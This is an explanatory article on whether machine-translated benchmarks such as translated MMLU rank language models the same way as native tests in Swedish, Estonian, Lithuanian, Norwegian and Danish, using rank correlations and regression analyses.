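In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) compared translated questions with questions about local topics. For each of 31 languages, they sampled paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages and discarded topics that are well known worldwide. Native speakers wrote 500 short-answer questions per language about the remaining paragraphs. Professional translators then translated the 500 English questions into the other 30 languages. A model could therefore be tested in Swedish, for example, both on questions about Swedish topics and on translations of questions written for English speakers.

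The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered only 34.4% of the local questions correctly. The three best models had almost the same average over all languages on local and translated questions, but individual languages could differ widely. GPT-4o's score on the translated questions ranged from 14 points lower than on the local ones to 22 points higher, depending on the language. Each language had 250 questions of each kind, so differences of up to about 8 points could be due to chance.

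Some of the difference comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than local knowledge, because different people wrote the questions for each language and some wrote easier ones. Tagalog had the second-highest local scores, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were simpler. The translated questions avoid this problem because they are the same in every language, but they test what models know about topics relevant to English speakers.

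The choice of questions did not change the order of the 11 models. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated data may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages need improvement. The ranking combines all the languages, so it might not show if two models changed places in Swedish and made the opposite change in Thai.

### Agreement with human votes

A developer could also judge a test by whether the models that users prefer score higher on it. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the rankings of 30 models on eight translated benchmarks with their rankings in Chatbot Arena's human votes, in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian.

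For Chinese, they also tested CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams. Its rank correlation with the human votes was 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for Global-MMLU. They take this as evidence that developers need localised benchmarks.

The evidence for that is thin. It comes from one native test in one language, and with 30 models, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.49 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.72. Some translated Chinese tests also agreed with the votes better than CMMLU did, with correlations of 0.82 for ARC and 0.86 for MGSM, a set of maths problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language and suffers less from translation. So what a test measures seems to affect its agreement with voters at least as much as where it was written.

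Chat arena votes are also a debatable standard for judging a knowledge test, because people may prefer a model for its style or its code, and neither has much to do with whether it knows Chinese history.

### Seven pairs of tests

Thellmann and colleagues compared DeepL translations of about 2,800 MMLU questions with native tests. They made seven comparisons, each within a single language.

Thellmann and colleagues' native tests in Estonian and Lithuanian come from *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 197,243 multiple-choice questions from local exams in 44 languages, including school exams, medical licensing exams and driving tests. Native speakers checked the newly collected questions against the original documents. The collection provides some evidence that local knowledge is harder for models even within one subject. GPT-4o did better on general history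 than on regional history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu.

The other five native tests are:

- Skolprov, from the Swedish university entrance exam and the licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists
- Exam-ET, from Estonian school exams
- the official Danish tests for citizenship and residence
- NRK-Quiz, from the quizzes of Norway's public broadcaster
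- SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish public figures and sports events

All of them are multiple-choice except SwedishFacts, in which the model has to write the answer.

To compare rankings, Thellmann and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models. If model A beats model B on both tests, the tests agree on that pair, and if A wins on one and B on the other, they disagree. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement,

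τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on each test. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. There are 406 pairs among 29 models, so ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the tests disagree on about 22 pairs. A tau of 0.51 means that they disagree on about 100.

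| Native test | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Tau with translated MMLU | Top-five models in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 |
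| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 labelled the questions for cultural sensitivity. On a sample of 500 questions, it agreed with the majority of three native-speaking annotators 90.6% of the time, and it labelled too many questions as sensitive.

Most of these correlations are high, even for the quiz about Norway. But a high tau is weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing, because strong models do well on almost everything. A model with 70 billion parameters would probably score higher than one with 360 million on both a chemistry exam and a spelling test.

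### What the translated score adds

Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether, of two models that are the same size and understand Swedish equally well, the one with the higher score on translated MMLU also does better on the Swedish exam.

They fitted two regressions for each pairing. The first predicts the native score y from the logarithm of the model's parameter count, s, and its score b on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. The second adds the score on translated MMLU, x:

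Model 1: y = α + β₁s + β₂b + error

Model 2: y = α + β₁s + β₂b + β₃x + error

R² is the share of the variation in native scores that a regression explains, and ΔR² is the gain in R² from adding translated MMLU to the regression. For Skolprov, size and Belebele explain 85.6% of the variation, and adding translated MMLU raises this to 98.4%, so ΔR² is 0.128.

Adding any variable raises R² a little, even one unrelated to the outcome, so an F-test checks whether the gain is larger than chance would produce. Thellmann and colleagues also drew 5,000 random samples of the 29 models, with replacement, to see how much the results varied. They then repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one family of models (such as Llama or Qwen) each time.

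They call a result robust if it passes all three checks, marginal if it passes the F-test but fails another check, and null if the F-test finds no significant gain and the range of plausible values for β₃ includes zero. The fourth column below, calculated from their results, shows what share of the first model's unexplained variation the translated score explains.

| Native test | Explained by size and Belebele | Gain from translated MMLU | Share of the remainder explained | Result |
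| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | Null |

The gain alone can be misleading because it depends on how much variation size and Belebele leave unexplained. It is larger for SwedishFacts than for Exam-ET, although translated MMLU clearly predicts Exam-ET scores better. Size and Belebele explain 95% of the variation in Exam-ET scores, so the gain there could not have exceeded 0.046. For SwedishFacts, they leave a large remainder, of which translated MMLU explains 5%. With 29 models, an unrelated variable would explain about 4% of the remainder on average.

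The marginal results depend on which models are in the sample. The Danish result loses significance when the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models are removed, and the Estonian result does when the Qwen models are removed.

Size and Belebele are crude measures of a model's general strength. Two models with 8 billion parameters can differ greatly in what they learned, so translated MMLU might help only because it measures general knowledge better. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues added each model's score on the English MMLU to the first regression. For Skolprov, this raised the explained variation only from 85.6% to 88.2%, and adding the Swedish translation then raised it by 10.5 percentage points. The Swedish scores evidently contain information that the English ones lack, presumably about how well a model can use its knowledge in Swedish. Six of the seven gains were significant in this analysis,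 including both marginal ones.

SwedishFacts remained the exception (p = 0.092), though the range of plausible values for β₃ was now slightly above zero. Translated MMLU may therefore weakly predict knowledge of Sweden, but 29 models are too few to establish this.

### Local knowledge or answer format

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when its content overlaps with that of the native test, and less well when the native test depends on local knowledge. Skolprov fits this conclusion well, since most of its questions are on medicine, mathematics and physics, which MMLU also covers. SwedishFacts, at the other extreme, also fits well. The five tests in between fit less well.

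The Norwegian quiz and the Lithuanian exams contain mostly culturally sensitive questions, yet translated MMLU predicts both well. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has few sensitive questions, but its result is only marginal. Its small size may be the reason, because a score of 50% on 224 questions has a standard error of more than 3 points, enough to change the ranking of models of similar strength. The overlap explanation also fits Exam-ET poorly, since about 30% of its questions test Estonian as a second language, which MMLU doesn't test, and its tau is still 0.88.

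SwedishFacts differs from the other tests in format as well as content. Kunz, who created it, had two student assistants write most of the questions about the hosts of *Sommar i P1*, a radio programme in which well-known Swedes talk about their lives. One of the sports questions asks what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides at Vätternrundan, a long-distance race. The test gives no answer options, so a model can't eliminate wrong ones or guess among them.

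Kunz's main measure checks whether the words of the correct answer appear in the model's reply, which favours models that write longer replies. When asked about Sven-Göran Eriksson's occupation, Llama 3 correctly called him a football coach and then listed teams he had never managed, but the answer still counted as correct. A ranking on such a test may partly reflect how models write.

Other studies help separate the two explanations by varying local content while keeping the format the same. All MultiLoKo questions require a short written answer, and the models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *INCLUDE-2.0*, using multiple-choice questions in 91 languages. They had GPT-5.5 label each question by the kind of knowledge it requires. "Region-anchored" questions concern a place but have answers that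 are easy to find in English, as with questions about a major historical event. "Region-embedded" questions depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources, for example about folk practices or traditional instruments.

Four leading commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on embedded questions than on anchored ones, so local knowledge is harder for models even in multiple-choice questions. But harder questions don't necessarily change how the models rank. Calculated from the published averages for 23 models, tau between the embedded questions and questions with no regional content, such as physics, is 0.87, compared with 0.51 for SwedishFacts.

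These comparisons suggest that local content alone does not reorder models much, and that the written answers contribute to the SwedishFacts result. However, both comparisons average over many languages, which could hide a reordering in any one of them. A model trained on an unusual amount of Swedish would stand out on facts about Sweden, but its average over 91 languages would hardly change.

Kunz's results show signs of such an effect. EuroLLM, a European model with 9 billion parameters, answered 23.1% of the questions correctly in Swedish, almost as many as a Gemma model three times its size (25.0%). AI Sweden's version of Llama 3, which was trained further on Scandinavian text, correctly answered 134 questions that the original missed, but missed 92 that the original got right. Neither parameter count nor a test of American school subjects would predict these differences.

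The native tests don't agree well with each other either. Thellmann and colleagues ranked the models on a set of culturally agnostic Swedish questions, nearly all from Skolprov, and on a set of culturally sensitive ones, nearly all from SwedishFacts. Tau between the two rankings was 0.63. An exam written by Swedes therefore predicts the ranking on SwedishFacts only slightly better than translated MMLU does, so translation can't be the main reason for the poor match. Researchers could fairly easily test whether the reason is local content or answer format by adding wrong options to the SwedishFacts questions, or removing the options from suitable Skolprov questions, and ranking the same models again.

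### Choosing between models

These results come from five northern European languages and one commercial translator that handles them fairly well. With a worse translator or a smaller language, translation errors would probably weaken the agreement. A better translator might strengthen the agreement for exams like Skolprov, but translated MMLU would still lack questions about local topics such as Swedish radio hosts.

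A correlation across 29 models of very different strength helps developers discard weak ones, but most developers choose between a few good candidates. On Skolprov, the pairing with the best agreement, the native and translated tests shared all of their top five models but only one of their top three. Romanou and colleagues found that the top-scoring model also varied by language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average on INCLUDE-2.0, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those 36, so the average was a reasonable guide for most languages.

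Translated tests may be least reliable for decisions about training data. In Idahl and colleagues' Norwegian experiment, models trained on native text did better on the national broadcaster's quiz questions but ended up behind on tests adapted from English. Translated MMLU predicted scores on the same broadcaster's quizzes well in Thellmann and colleagues' sample, but that sample consists mostly of general multilingual models, whose knowledge of Norway probably grows along with their other knowledge. When a developer changes the training text to improve local knowledge, that knowledge can improve without the rest improving, and only a native test would show the gain.
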